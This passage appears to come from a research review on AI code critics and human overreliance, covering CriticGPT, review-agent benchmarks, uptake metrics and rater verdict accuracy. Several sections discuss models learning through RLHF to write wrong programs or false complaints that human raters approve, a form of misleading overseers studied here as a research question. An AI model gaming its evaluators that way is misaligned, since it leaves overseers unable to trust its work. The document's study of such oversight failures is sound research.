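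Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix on tests. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse, they overturned the rejection. On HumanEval, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while most models accepted slightly more buggy programs. But the method used the benchmark's own tests, which also determined which programs counted as correct. Reviewers who already had such tests would need the model's judgment much less.

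These results probably overstate the problem for current reviewers, which are stronger and can run code. The tasks were small functions with short descriptions, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that some descriptions allow more than one reasonable reading, so a few rejections may have been defensible. Even so, the rates are too high for researchers to assume a critic won't flag correct code.

### Bugs that the critic misses

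Detecting omission would require comparing how often teams and people working alone caught the bugs that CriticGPT missed. McAleese and colleagues report neither figure. Their data could have supported the comparison, at least for planted bugs, because raters scored whether each critique included the known bug.

Teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, which is compatible with omission but does not establish it. Suppose CriticGPT finds 70 of 100 bugs, and people alone find 30, including 10 that CriticGPT misses. A team that kept all of CriticGPT's real findings and searched as carefully as people do alone would catch 80. If the team catches only 70, raters may have stopped searching for themselves, or they may have kept searching but deleted some of CriticGPT's correct comments. A team could also match CriticGPT because people alone would have found almost none of the bugs it missed.

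The benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much people could add. It tests review agents, which can explore a whole project before they comment. It has 1,800 tasks, 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private code repositories at one company. In each task, the agent reviews a pull request, a proposed change that developers discuss before merging it into the project. The agent is not told that the change contains a bug, and it ranks its findings by severity.

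People had confirmed all the bugs. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the change was merged in half of the open-source tasks, and had missed it in the other half, where somebody fixed it later. Yang and colleagues traced each later fix back to the change that introduced the fault. They checked 40 of their bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real faults that a reviewer could have found. A majority vote of three language models determined whether an agent's findings included the known bug, and the results closely matched human judgements on a sample.

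The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had found and 64.2% of those they had missed. Performance on the private repositories was up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the surrounding project.

Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. No team did this, because the benchmark tests agents without a person. The calculation assumes that people would still find every bug they found originally, which gives 50%, and adds the agent's 64.2% of the other half:

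**50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%**

People's 50% reflects how the researchers built the benchmark, not how well people review. But the gap of 10.2 percentage points between 82.1% and the agent's 71.9% is useful, because it represents bugs that reviewers found and the agent missed. A team would miss these bugs too if its human members checked only what the agent had flagged. In a benchmark of known bugs such as this one, that loss could be easy to overlook, because the team would still catch far more bugs than the reviewers did alone.

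The benchmark measures recall only, so it does not establish how many of an agent's other findings were false. This affects how one should interpret the progress between models over five months:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Known bug in the first finding | 36% | 42% |
| Known bug in the first five findings | 48% | 72% |

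The newer model was moderately better at putting the known bug first. Counting the first five findings gives it a larger lead, but much of that lead comes from its longer reviews, since the older model seldom wrote five findings. The extra findings may include real bugs that nobody had recorded, as well as false alarms that a human reviewer would have to recognise. Asking Claude Opus 4.8 for more comprehensive reviews similarly raised its average number of findings from 2.8 to 4.7 and its recall over the first five from 58% to 64%.

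Agents sometimes missed a bug because they assumed the code's author was right. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do. In another task, Claude Opus 5 used the faulty line as its standard for checking the rest of the file. A developer may take such a review as independent confirmation when the agent has only repeated the author's claim.

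Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee that the code is safe. They report fewer follow-up fixes after merged changes, which is encouraging but does not show whether people have become less careful, because the AI reviewer may catch enough bugs to hide a decline in human attention. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received an AI-written review looked at different parts of the code and found more low-severity problems, but did not find more high-severity ones or finish sooner. The review evidently directed their attention, perhaps away from some bugs it did not mention.

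## Preferences between critiques and uptake of their comments

Researchers need programs with known bugs to count how many a critique catches. They can also ask raters which of several critiques is best, or record uptake, meaning whether people keep a critic's comments or change code because of them. Uptake is the closest equivalent in critic studies to the acceptance rate for code suggestions, and it has a similar weakness as a measure of overreliance.

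### How raters choose between critiques

In the study by McAleese and colleagues, raters compared unlabelled critiques in groups of four, and finished by scoring each one relative to the others, from 1 for the worst to 7 for the best. Raters were instructed to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, and they had to explain their ratings. Nobody rated their own critiques in the evaluation. When contractors rated their own while training data was being collected, they typically gave higher scores than independent raters did.

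Raters may still have been able to guess from their length which critiques came from a model. In the training data on planted bugs, critiques by models averaged 310 tokens (pieces of words), while those by people averaged 126.

Four critiques make six pairs, and in each pair the critique with the higher score wins. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so 50 wins, 25 ties and 25 losses give a win rate of 62.5%.

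To put several sources of critiques on one scale, the researchers calculated Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. If critics X and Y have Elo scores *x* and *y*, the estimated probability that a rater prefers X's critique is:

**P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((y − x) ÷ 400))**

The same formula can turn a win rate into a difference in points:

**x − y = 400 × log₁₀(P ÷ (1 − P))**

Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Equal scores predict a win rate of 50%, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76%. A win rate of 62.8% corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.628 ÷ 0.372), or about 91 points.

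Elo scores assume that one number can describe how much raters like each critic. If critic X leads Y by 91 points and Y leads Z by 91, X should beat Z about 74% of the time. This prediction could fail if raters prefer X to Y because X is more accurate, but prefer Z to X because Z is briefer.

### CriticGPT's win rates

McAleese and colleagues published these win rates for natural errors. A team is a contractor who started from CriticGPT's comments.

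| Comparison | Win rate | Published 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors alone | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 | 58 to 67 | 91 |
| Teams against contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 | 56 to 65 | 73 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 | 57 to 69 | 90 |

Readers used to 95% intervals could easily overestimate the precision of these results, which have 69% intervals. A 69% interval covers about one standard error on each side of the estimate, so a 95% interval is nearly twice as wide. Even the 95% intervals exclude 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the preferences.

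The difference between 62.8% for CriticGPT and 60.4% for the teams is too small to show that raters liked one more than the other. It is a little surprising that raters did not clearly prefer the teams' critiques, which contained fewer hallucinated bugs. Raters may have given false claims little weight, failed to recognise some of them, or disliked something else about the teams' critiques.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's and to the contractors' by almost the same margin, so the Elo formula implies that they liked ChatGPT's critiques about as much as the contractors'. This comparison is indirect and imprecise, but it counts against the idea that raters simply prefer the way models write.

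On planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, a lead of over 240 Elo points. Planted bugs are harder for people to find, and CriticGPT trained mostly on them. Raters also saw a description of the bug, so they could tell when a contractor's critique had missed it. The higher win rate probably reflects both how many more planted bugs CriticGPT caught and how its critiques read.

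### How often raters agree

McAleese and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether two raters who had assessed the same pair of critiques preferred the same one. The researchers broke ties at random, so raters with no shared standard would agree about half the time. Agreement on overall preference was low for ordinary ChatGPT code answers with low ratings, where raters saw no description of a known bug. It was significantly higher for planted bugs, which were described to raters.

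The description probably explains much of the improvement, because it gives both raters the same thing to look for. But the two sets of programs differed in other ways, including how severe their bugs were. A cleaner test would show the same critiques to two groups of raters and give only one group the description.

When agreement among raters is low, the same win rate could reflect a mild preference in every comparison or a stronger preference in only some of them. For example, if raters chose at random in half of all comparisons and preferred CriticGPT in 75% of the rest, its win rate would be 62.5%, almost the same as the published figure.

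High agreement would not prove that the preferences are sound either, because two raters who like confident explanations may agree on a critique that is confidently wrong. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects preferences and may make a model look better than it is. They also suspect that disagreement between raters is why critics trained without planted bugs did worse, since inconsistent ratings are harder for a reward model to learn from.

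### A preferred critique may not lead to a better judgement

A preference is a judgement about a critique as a piece of text. Raters who compare critiques in these experiments have already read a description of the bug and do not have to decide whether the program is acceptable. They can dismiss a false claim that would persuade a rater who uses the critique in ordinary work, without such a description.

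McAleese and colleagues give an example of how hard it can be to compare critiques. One critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another raises two quibbles and contains no explicit errors. The first is more useful to a reader who checks each comment and discards the false one. A reader who follows every comment in it would fix the serious bug but might also damage working code. The better critique therefore depends partly on how much the reader relies on it, which the overall rating does not measure.

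The researchers also used the overall ratings as the target when they trained CriticGPT with RLHF. Wen and colleagues showed that such training can raise approval of programs much faster than it raises their quality. A critic could similarly learn to write false complaints that raters find convincing. This probably does not explain all of raters' preference for CriticGPT, since it also caught more planted bugs than ChatGPT and reported fewer hallucinated ones.

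### Comments that contractors kept or deleted

In McAleese and colleagues' team sessions, contractors often left CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

The deletions are evidence that contractors did not just submit whatever CriticGPT wrote. But the deleted comments may have described either hallucinated bugs or real ones that were hard to understand.

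Raters can keep a comment in a pre-filled form by doing nothing, but they have to act to delete it. With autocomplete, a programmer has to act to accept a suggestion and can reject it by typing on. An inattentive rater would therefore keep most of a critic's comments, while an inattentive programmer might accept few suggestions. This is one reason not to compare the share of comments that raters keep with figures such as the 11.3% of suggestions that participants accepted in *The RealHumanEval*. Saunders and colleagues' labelers had to press a button to copy a critique, so their choices were closer to those of a programmer accepting a suggestion.

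### Developers who wanted the AI to go first

Preferences can also concern how people work with an AI reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a review assistant at WirelessCar, a company in Gothenburg. Ten employees, mostly software engineers, each reviewed the same two pull requests, one with each version. One version began with a summary of the change and a list of possible problems, while the other only answered the reviewer's questions. The researchers varied which pull request came with which version. Both versions used OpenAI's o4-mini model and could search the code and the original feature request.

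Participants generally preferred the version in which the AI went first, especially for large pull requests and unfamiliar code. Some preferred the on-demand version for code they knew well or when they wanted full control of the review. One was evenly split between the two, and another suggested looking for problems alone before asking the assistant for any others.

The researchers designed the on-demand version partly because earlier work suggested that reviewers may overlook other parts of the code when an AI highlights certain lines. One participant worried about this with the AI-led version, saying "maybe I could miss something else". But another guessed that a team that now misses 10 problems might miss only two with such a tool.

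The experiment cannot show which of them was right, because its data were interviews and the researchers' notes. The researchers did not measure how many bugs participants found or how many wrong suggestions they followed. Interviews were a reasonable way to learn how developers wanted to work with the assistant, which was the study's aim. But the participants liked the AI-led version most where they knew the code least, which is also where they would find its mistakes hardest to spot. Their preference is therefore consistent with both useful help and overreliance.

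### Code changes after a reviewer's comment

OpenAI's deployed code reviewer provides evidence on a much larger scale. Trębacz and colleagues report that by October 2025 it was reviewing every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside. Pull request authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive.

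Such figures are worth collecting because they are easy to gather once the reviewer is in use and come from people working on code they are responsible for. In a talk on the work of Trębacz and colleagues, Maja Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code that was not their own. The author of a change usually knows more about what it is meant to do. Editing code also takes more effort than giving a comment a high rating.

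But the author's response is still an unreliable guide to whether a comment was right. Trębacz described several occasions when she first thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. If she had stopped earlier, the log would have recorded a correct comment as not acted on. An author in a hurry can make the opposite mistake and change sound code because a comment seems plausible.

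Like an acceptance rate, uptake counts right and wrong advice together, so developers could be adopting wrong advice at very different rates and still produce the 52.7% figure. Uptake will also tend to rise if a reviewer posts only the comments it is most confident about, much as hiding unpromising code suggestions raises the acceptance rate. OpenAI's preference for precision over recall may well make its reviewer more useful, but it makes uptake a poor way to compare it with a reviewer that comments more freely.

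Pull request authors made a change after 53% of the reviewer's comments on code written by people, compared with 46% of its comments on code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on AI-written code, but acknowledge that the two kinds of pull request may differ. The lower rate could mean that the comments on Codex's code were less accurate, or that people were less willing to question code they had delegated. The difference is hard to interpret without an independent judgement of the comments.

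Authors often use Codex to make the changes, too. The code writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so one model may write, criticise and repair the code, while the log records a decision by the author.

Uptake also excludes reviews without comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written by itself, leaving 64% without comments. In her talk, Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the review as a check that code was safe to deploy. OpenAI monitors how many problems the reviewer misses, which she said was not yet a prominent issue. This monitoring gives better evidence about missed bugs than uptake does, although it includes only the problems that someone later discovers.

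### When a comment counts as resolved

Researchers outside the companies that build these tools often measure uptake more crudely, by whether someone marked the discussion of a comment as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Project members marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Codex's rate is close to OpenAI's 52.7%, but the two count different events, since people can resolve a discussion without changing the code and can also leave it open after making a change.

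The second case was common among the unresolved comments that drew a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the pull request's author had answered an unresolved comment. The author had accepted the comment in 114 discussions (24%), said that the code was deliberate in 112 (24%), and said that the comment was wrong in 67 (14%). These replies may not represent the rest, because authors answered only 655 of the 15,652 unresolved comments.

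Copilot's rate may be higher than Codex's partly because its comments required easier changes. About 20% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned documentation, while almost 89% of Codex's concerned functional defects, which are usually harder to correct. The difference in rates therefore does not establish that developers trusted Copilot more.

The form of a comment also matters. Cynthia and colleagues judged whether people found a comment useful mainly by whether a person had resolved it, and the strongest predictor was a suggested code change that the developer could apply directly. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments and found that developers were more likely to change code after short comments, comments that contained code and reviews they had requested. Specific comments may be better, but they are also easier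 to follow without much thought. Applying a reviewer's suggested code is both uptake of a comment and acceptance of a code suggestion.

Even a real change to the code may not fix the fault a reviewer raised. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The programmer adds a check for negative numbers, which fixes the reviewer's example, but the function still accepts zero. A later version fixes this, but a further change elsewhere in the code brings the fault back. A log that counts changes made after comments would record the first, incomplete repair as a success.

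A change can also introduce a new fault. In an automated test by Imbue (2026), an AI company, one model revised code in response to another model's review. In one case, the revising model added the tests the reviewer had asked for but also rewrote a rounding calculation, which made an existing test fail. No person took part, so the case is not evidence of human overreliance. But it illustrates why a change that follows a comment should not automatically count as an improvement, particularly when authors let an AI make the change.

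As with code suggestions, researchers could calculate a wrong-advice adoption rate only if experts also judged the comments that authors ignored. This would be slow and expensive even for a random sample, as Trębacz's hour of investigation suggests. Researchers cannot use the authors' own responses as the ground truth instead, because an author who relies too heavily on the reviewer will treat its wrong comments as correct.

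## Whether the reviewer's final judgement is right

A rater's final verdict on a program may be pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two programs. Companies that train models on ratings use the verdict, so catching a bug helps them only if it leads the rater to a better one. Researchers can measure this outcome directly if they have a ground truth:

**verdict accuracy = verdicts that match the ground truth ÷ all verdicts**

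Suppose a rater judges 100 programs, of which 20 are faulty. Without a critic, the rater rejects 10 of the faulty programs and 4 of the 80 sound ones, so 86 verdicts are right. With a critic, the rater rejects 16 of the faulty programs but also 14 of the sound ones, so 82 verdicts are right. The rater catches 80% of the faulty programs instead of 50%, but verdict accuracy falls. A company that worries most about faulty code might still prefer the second result, but to decide, it needs to know both how often the rater accepts faulty programs and how often the rater rejects sound ones.

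Catching a bug can also leave the verdict unchanged. For example, a rater choosing between two programs may still prefer the same one after the critic finds a serious bug in each.

### From bugs caught to better models

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they measured raters' performance "somewhat indirectly", mainly by bug inclusion. Their case for critics therefore depends on the assumptions that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and that better ratings lead to a better model.

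The example above shows how the first step can fail. The second can fail even when ratings become more accurate, if the critic introduces the consistent bias that McAleese and colleagues warn about. Suppose raters without a critic choose the worse of two programs 30% of the time, with no pattern to their mistakes. Given enough comparisons, a reward model can still learn what better programs have in common. With a critic, the raters choose wrongly only 20% of the time, but always because the critic objects to a good library. The reward model will then learn to penalise that library, and the company will train its model to avoid it.

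### Choosing between a right and a wrong program

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe experiments that did measure verdicts. They used competitive programming problems, with test suites as ground truth. ChatGPT rarely solved the harder problems, so the researchers generated many solutions to each and collected pairs in which one program passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors saw both programs with a critique of each and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code.

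Contractors did slightly better with critiques, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so a better critic would have had plenty of room to help.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power compared with the process that produced the solutions. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts needs about 50 attempts on average to produce one correct program, whereas the critic had one attempt at each program and did not find the bugs. The critic was also an early version, without the search step that later made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive. The researchers did not test in depth whether more computing power would have helped.

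If this explanation is right, the critic failed before the contractors had to decide anything, so the experiment is a weak test of whether raters reach the right verdict once a critic has found the real bug. It does show that a critic that succeeds on planted bugs may not help on harder problems.

The contractors may also have had trouble telling good complaints from bad ones. One program in each pair was correct, so any serious fault the critic reported in it was false. A contractor who read equally confident complaints about both programs would have learned little about which was correct. Some contractors may also have switched to the right program while others switched away from it, and these changes would offset each other in the average. McAleese and colleagues do not report these changes, so the added error on pairs where the critic was misleading is unknown.

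The conditions were harsher than in McAleese and colleagues' main experiments, where contractors could run code and typically took about fifty minutes. Being unable to run code matters especially for competition problems, where a program may fail only on unusual inputs. The result therefore may not apply to ordinary rating. But critics are meant for tasks that people struggle to judge alone, and McAleese and colleagues expect this kind of test to become more useful as critics improve.

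### Answers that a first rater called flawless

When McAleese and colleagues had "flawless" answers re-rated, contractors who saw a critique from CriticGPT substantially downgraded 24%, and second raters without critiques downgraded 6%. The difference can't all be attributed to the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT is even slightly good at identifying bad answers, the first group will contain a higher proportion of them, and raters would downgrade more of that group even without reading the critiques.

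Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, and a second rater without a critique would downgrade 60 of them, or 6%. CriticGPT reports problems in 250, and raters who see the critiques downgrade 60 of those, or 24%. At least three explanations would produce exactly these figures:

| Explanation | Flagged answers that raters would downgrade without a critique | Extra downgrades with a critique | Are the extra downgrades right? |
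|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: CriticGPT flags the answers that a second rater would downgrade anyway | 60 | 0 | There are none |
| Discovery: the critiques reveal real faults that raters would miss | 15 | 45 | Yes |
| Deference: raters believe false complaints | 15 | 45 | No |

The true explanation is probably a mixture. Raters did not simply defer to CriticGPT, since in 76% of the cases they did not say it had found a substantial problem. But a rater who rejects most complaints may still accept some false ones.

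The two groups also answered different questions. Raters in the first group said whether the critique had found a serious problem, so their question directed them to a particular complaint. Second raters without a critique had to find a problem themselves before they could lower the rating.

Researchers could fairly easily rule out selection by taking only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged and randomly choosing which raters saw the critiques. The difference in downgrades between the two groups would then be the effect of the critiques. Separating discovery from deference would still require a ground truth, because the ratings don't show whether a downgrade was correct. A test suite could not have provided one for most of these answers, because they were not code.

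McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT identified hundreds of errors in data rated "flawless". Many of these may well be real, but the people who counted them as errors had just read CriticGPT's argument for each one.

### Developers who started from an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recorded both which of an AI's comments people kept and which known problems they found. The 29 participants averaged 11.4 years of programming experience, and all but one worked as professional developers. They reviewed six small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, each available in Java and Python. The researchers had planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Most were structure or documentation problems that make code harder to maintain, and about a quarter to a third were functional bugs.

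The study compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the manual condition, participants wrote a review from scratch. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 at the time. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it was automatically generated. In the second and third conditions, participants could keep, edit or delete the review's comments and add their own.

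| | Manual | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the prepared review (average) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Prepared issues that participants kept (average) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Total time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
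| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that participants kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average. Dividing the average number of issues kept (7.1) by the average number ChatGPT raised (8.8) gives 81%, so the 89% is probably the average of each review's percentage, which gives reviews with few issues as much weight as reviews with many.

The researchers take this to mean that participants considered most of the issues ChatGPT raised valid, but it does not establish that they were. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues. The study has no separate count of false ones, so the rate at which participants adopted wrong advice cannot be calculated.

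Participants in the experiment kept far more of the issues the AI raised than working projects seem to adopt. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. But participants could keep a comment by doing nothing, as could the contractors with CriticGPT's pre-filled forms, so the higher rate in the experiment does not show that participants were unusually trusting.

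#### More comments, but no more of the planted issues

Reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments contained significantly more issues than manual reviews, but participants found the same median share of the planted issues with and without ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's reviews already included 42% of the planted issues on average, so participants seem to have added few. ChatGPT missed, for example, a hexadecimal conversion that mistakenly used base 8 instead of base 16.

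If reviewers who find 50% of the issues alone had kept everything correct in ChatGPT's reviews and searched the remaining 58% equally well, they would have found about 71% in total:

**42% + (50% × 58%) = 71%**

The actual figure of 50% implies that participants given ChatGPT's list found only about 14% of the issues it had missed. This is what we would expect if people stop looking once they have an AI's list. But the 14% is a rough estimate, because it combines an average with a median and assumes that participants kept all the correct comments. People working alone may also find mostly the same easy issues as ChatGPT, in which case participants given its list would have had little to add even if they searched as carefully as they would have alone. Comparing how often each group found the issues that ChatGPT missed would help settle this, and the data are public.

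The study is also too small to show that ChatGPT's reviews made no difference. The estimated odds of finding a planted issue were almost the same with and without them, but the published standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to about double. For an issue that reviewers find 50% of the time without ChatGPT's review, that interval corresponds to finding it between 33% and 66% of the time with one. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be underpowered and call for replications.

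According to the paper, ChatGPT's reviews helped people find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, where 3 meant that the issue should block approval of the code. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that people found manually 1.8, and the additional ones from ChatGPT 1.6. ChatGPT's additional issues were therefore less severe on average, but "high-severity" overstates the planted issues, many of which concerned maintenance. The two developers' agreement was also only modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.315.

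#### Where the reviewers looked

ChatGPT's comments also influenced which parts of the code participants commented on. Manual reviews covered 484 different lines between them, compared with 371 for reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments. Manual reviewers differed more from one another in which lines they covered, though the average manual review did not cover more lines. For the Java version of a number converter, three manual reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three issues for the three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments.

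Some of this overlap is automatic, because reviewers who keep the same prepared comments will mention the same lines. The overlap therefore does not prove that they searched less elsewhere. But it matters for teams that rely on several reviewers to catch different problems, because a second reviewer may add less if everyone starts from the same AI review.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before consulting the AI. This would not save time, but starting from an AI review did not save time either. Participants with prepared reviews took longer on average, although the differences were not significant and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Participants were also not significantly more confident with a prepared review. The researchers suggest that a list of problems does little to help a reviewer understand the program.

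#### What happened when every comment was right

Participants kept almost all of the correct issues in the complete review, so they usually reported every planted issue. They were willing to use good comments that they believed came from an AI. The poor result with ChatGPT's real reviews therefore probably did not come from general distrust of the AI, and better reviews would have led participants to report more of the planted issues.

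The complete review cannot show whether this trust was excessive, because someone who kept every comment without reading it would have reported the same planted issues as someone who checked them all. Participants probably did some checking, because they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for manual reviewers. Researchers would have to mix plausible false comments into the complete review to find out whether participants could reject bad advice.

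Participants also kept looking for other problems when given a prepared review. Excluding the prepared issues they kept, their final reviews contained an average of about 5.6 issues with the complete review and 4.7 with ChatGPT's, compared with 7.7 in manual reviews. Some decline is expected, since the prepared reviews already listed issues that participants might have found themselves.

Participants in the study did not give a final verdict on whether to approve the program, so the study measures adoption and detection but not whether reviewers reached the right verdict. A reviewer who listed a serious bug among a dozen minor complaints might still have approved the code.

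### Wrong programs that people approved

Wen and colleagues collected students' verdicts on code and compared them with a ground truth, but the students worked without a critic. The students approved 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% afterwards. For a fair comparison, both figures include only problems that the model got wrong both times. Across correct and incorrect programs together, the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, near the 50% that random guessing would produce.

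The students were at least as careful with the programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the later wrong programs were more likely to pass such tests. One passed all four tests that a student wrote, but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark. The later programs were also harder to read, so students depended more on their own tests. Nine of the ten students made more errors after RLHF, though with so few people the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.049).

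Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a reward for passing all the benchmark's tests. Approval of wrong programs rose much less with this version, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than RLHF itself, caused most of the original increase.

Later criticism weakens the study's claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiments' code. In the reading comprehension task, the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

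Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had hardly changed. They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text. However, when they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The choice of model or another change to the training must therefore have contributed too. They did not repeat the part of the study in which people judged the answers.

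This matters because only the reading experiment used real human preferences. Chandna and colleagues found flaws in the programming experiment as well. The training software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the model to write dense code that students found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment with the flaws fixed, so how much the flaws affected the results is unknown.

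The criticism is about why the model came to write misleading programs, so the students' verdicts are still useful evidence of how easily people can approve wrong code. This holds even if ordinary training would produce fewer misleading programs.

### Code that carries an AI label

People might judge code more accurately if they knew that an AI had written it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested how labelling code as AI-written affects reviewers' attention. In the study, 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw the same code with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

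Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line section, but made little difference for very short sections. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers measured thoroughness by the average distance participants' eyes jumped between points, with shorter jumps indicating closer reading, and the label did not change this distance.

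The label also led twelve participants to judge the code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to check the code's style and consistency, while those who trusted AI less concentrated on the code's logic. A reviewer who trusts AI could therefore spend more time on the code and still overlook a logical error. But the eye-tracking data showed no consistent difference between people who changed their criteria and those who did not.

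Extra time may still help. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but this correlation does not prove that looking longer was the cause. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* also found signs of extra effort outside the laboratory, where human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

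Khojah and colleagues had most of what they needed to measure verdicts, because they had planted faults in the files and participants chose whether to approve each file, comment on it or request changes. The researchers deliberately did not score whether participants found the faults, and told participants this in advance. Every file contained faults, so even a count of correct verdicts could not have shown whether the label led people to reject code without faults.

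## Which claims can be compared, and which cannot

One programming task appears in both kinds of study. Perry and colleagues asked participants for a Python function that opens the file at a given path, but only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". McAleese and colleagues put the same question to GPT-4 and had CriticGPT review the answer.

### One task, two kinds of evidence

A secure function first works out where the file really is and then compares whole directory names. If a function only checks whether the path starts with "/safedir", an attacker can get around the check in at least three ways. The path "/safedir/../secret" passes but leaves the directory, because ".." means the directory above. A symlink inside "/safedir" can point to a file somewhere else. A neighbouring directory such as "/safedir2" also passes, because its name starts with "/safedir".

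Perry and colleagues called an answer partially secure if it stopped either ".." or symlinks but not both, and insecure if it stopped neither. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | With the assistant (33 people) | Without it (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) |
| Partially secure | 4 (12%) | 1 (7%) |
| Insecure | 24 (73%) | 7 (50%) |
| Not rated | 1 (3%) | 2 (14%) |

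The difference between 12% and 29% is uncertain because only four people in each group gave a fully secure answer, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.21. The researchers' regression also found no significant effect of the assistant (p = 0.562), but it measures a different outcome because it counts partially secure answers as secure. It estimates that the assistant cut the odds of a secure or partially secure answer by about 40%, with a 95% interval ranging from a cut of about 90% to more than triple the odds. The data therefore fit both serious harm and a real benefit. The evidence is better for a narrower effect, that people with the assistant were more likely to mishandle symlinks (p = 0.019).

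One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then told it not to open files outside "/safedir". The assistant added a check that the path starts with "/safedir", and the participant accepted the code. Participants who gave secure answers tended either to know already that they had to work out the file's real path or to learn this on the web.

Participants copied only about 5% of the assistant's outputs on this task, yet 73% of those who had the assistant (24 people) made symlink mistakes that the researchers linked to it. The researchers counted a mistake if the assistant contributed to it at all, even alongside the participant or a website. Participants queried the assistant 4.6 times per task on average, so if this task was typical, the group saw about 150 outputs and copied seven or eight. Even if a different person made each copy, most of the 24 must have taken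 the faulty approach from the assistant without copying its code.

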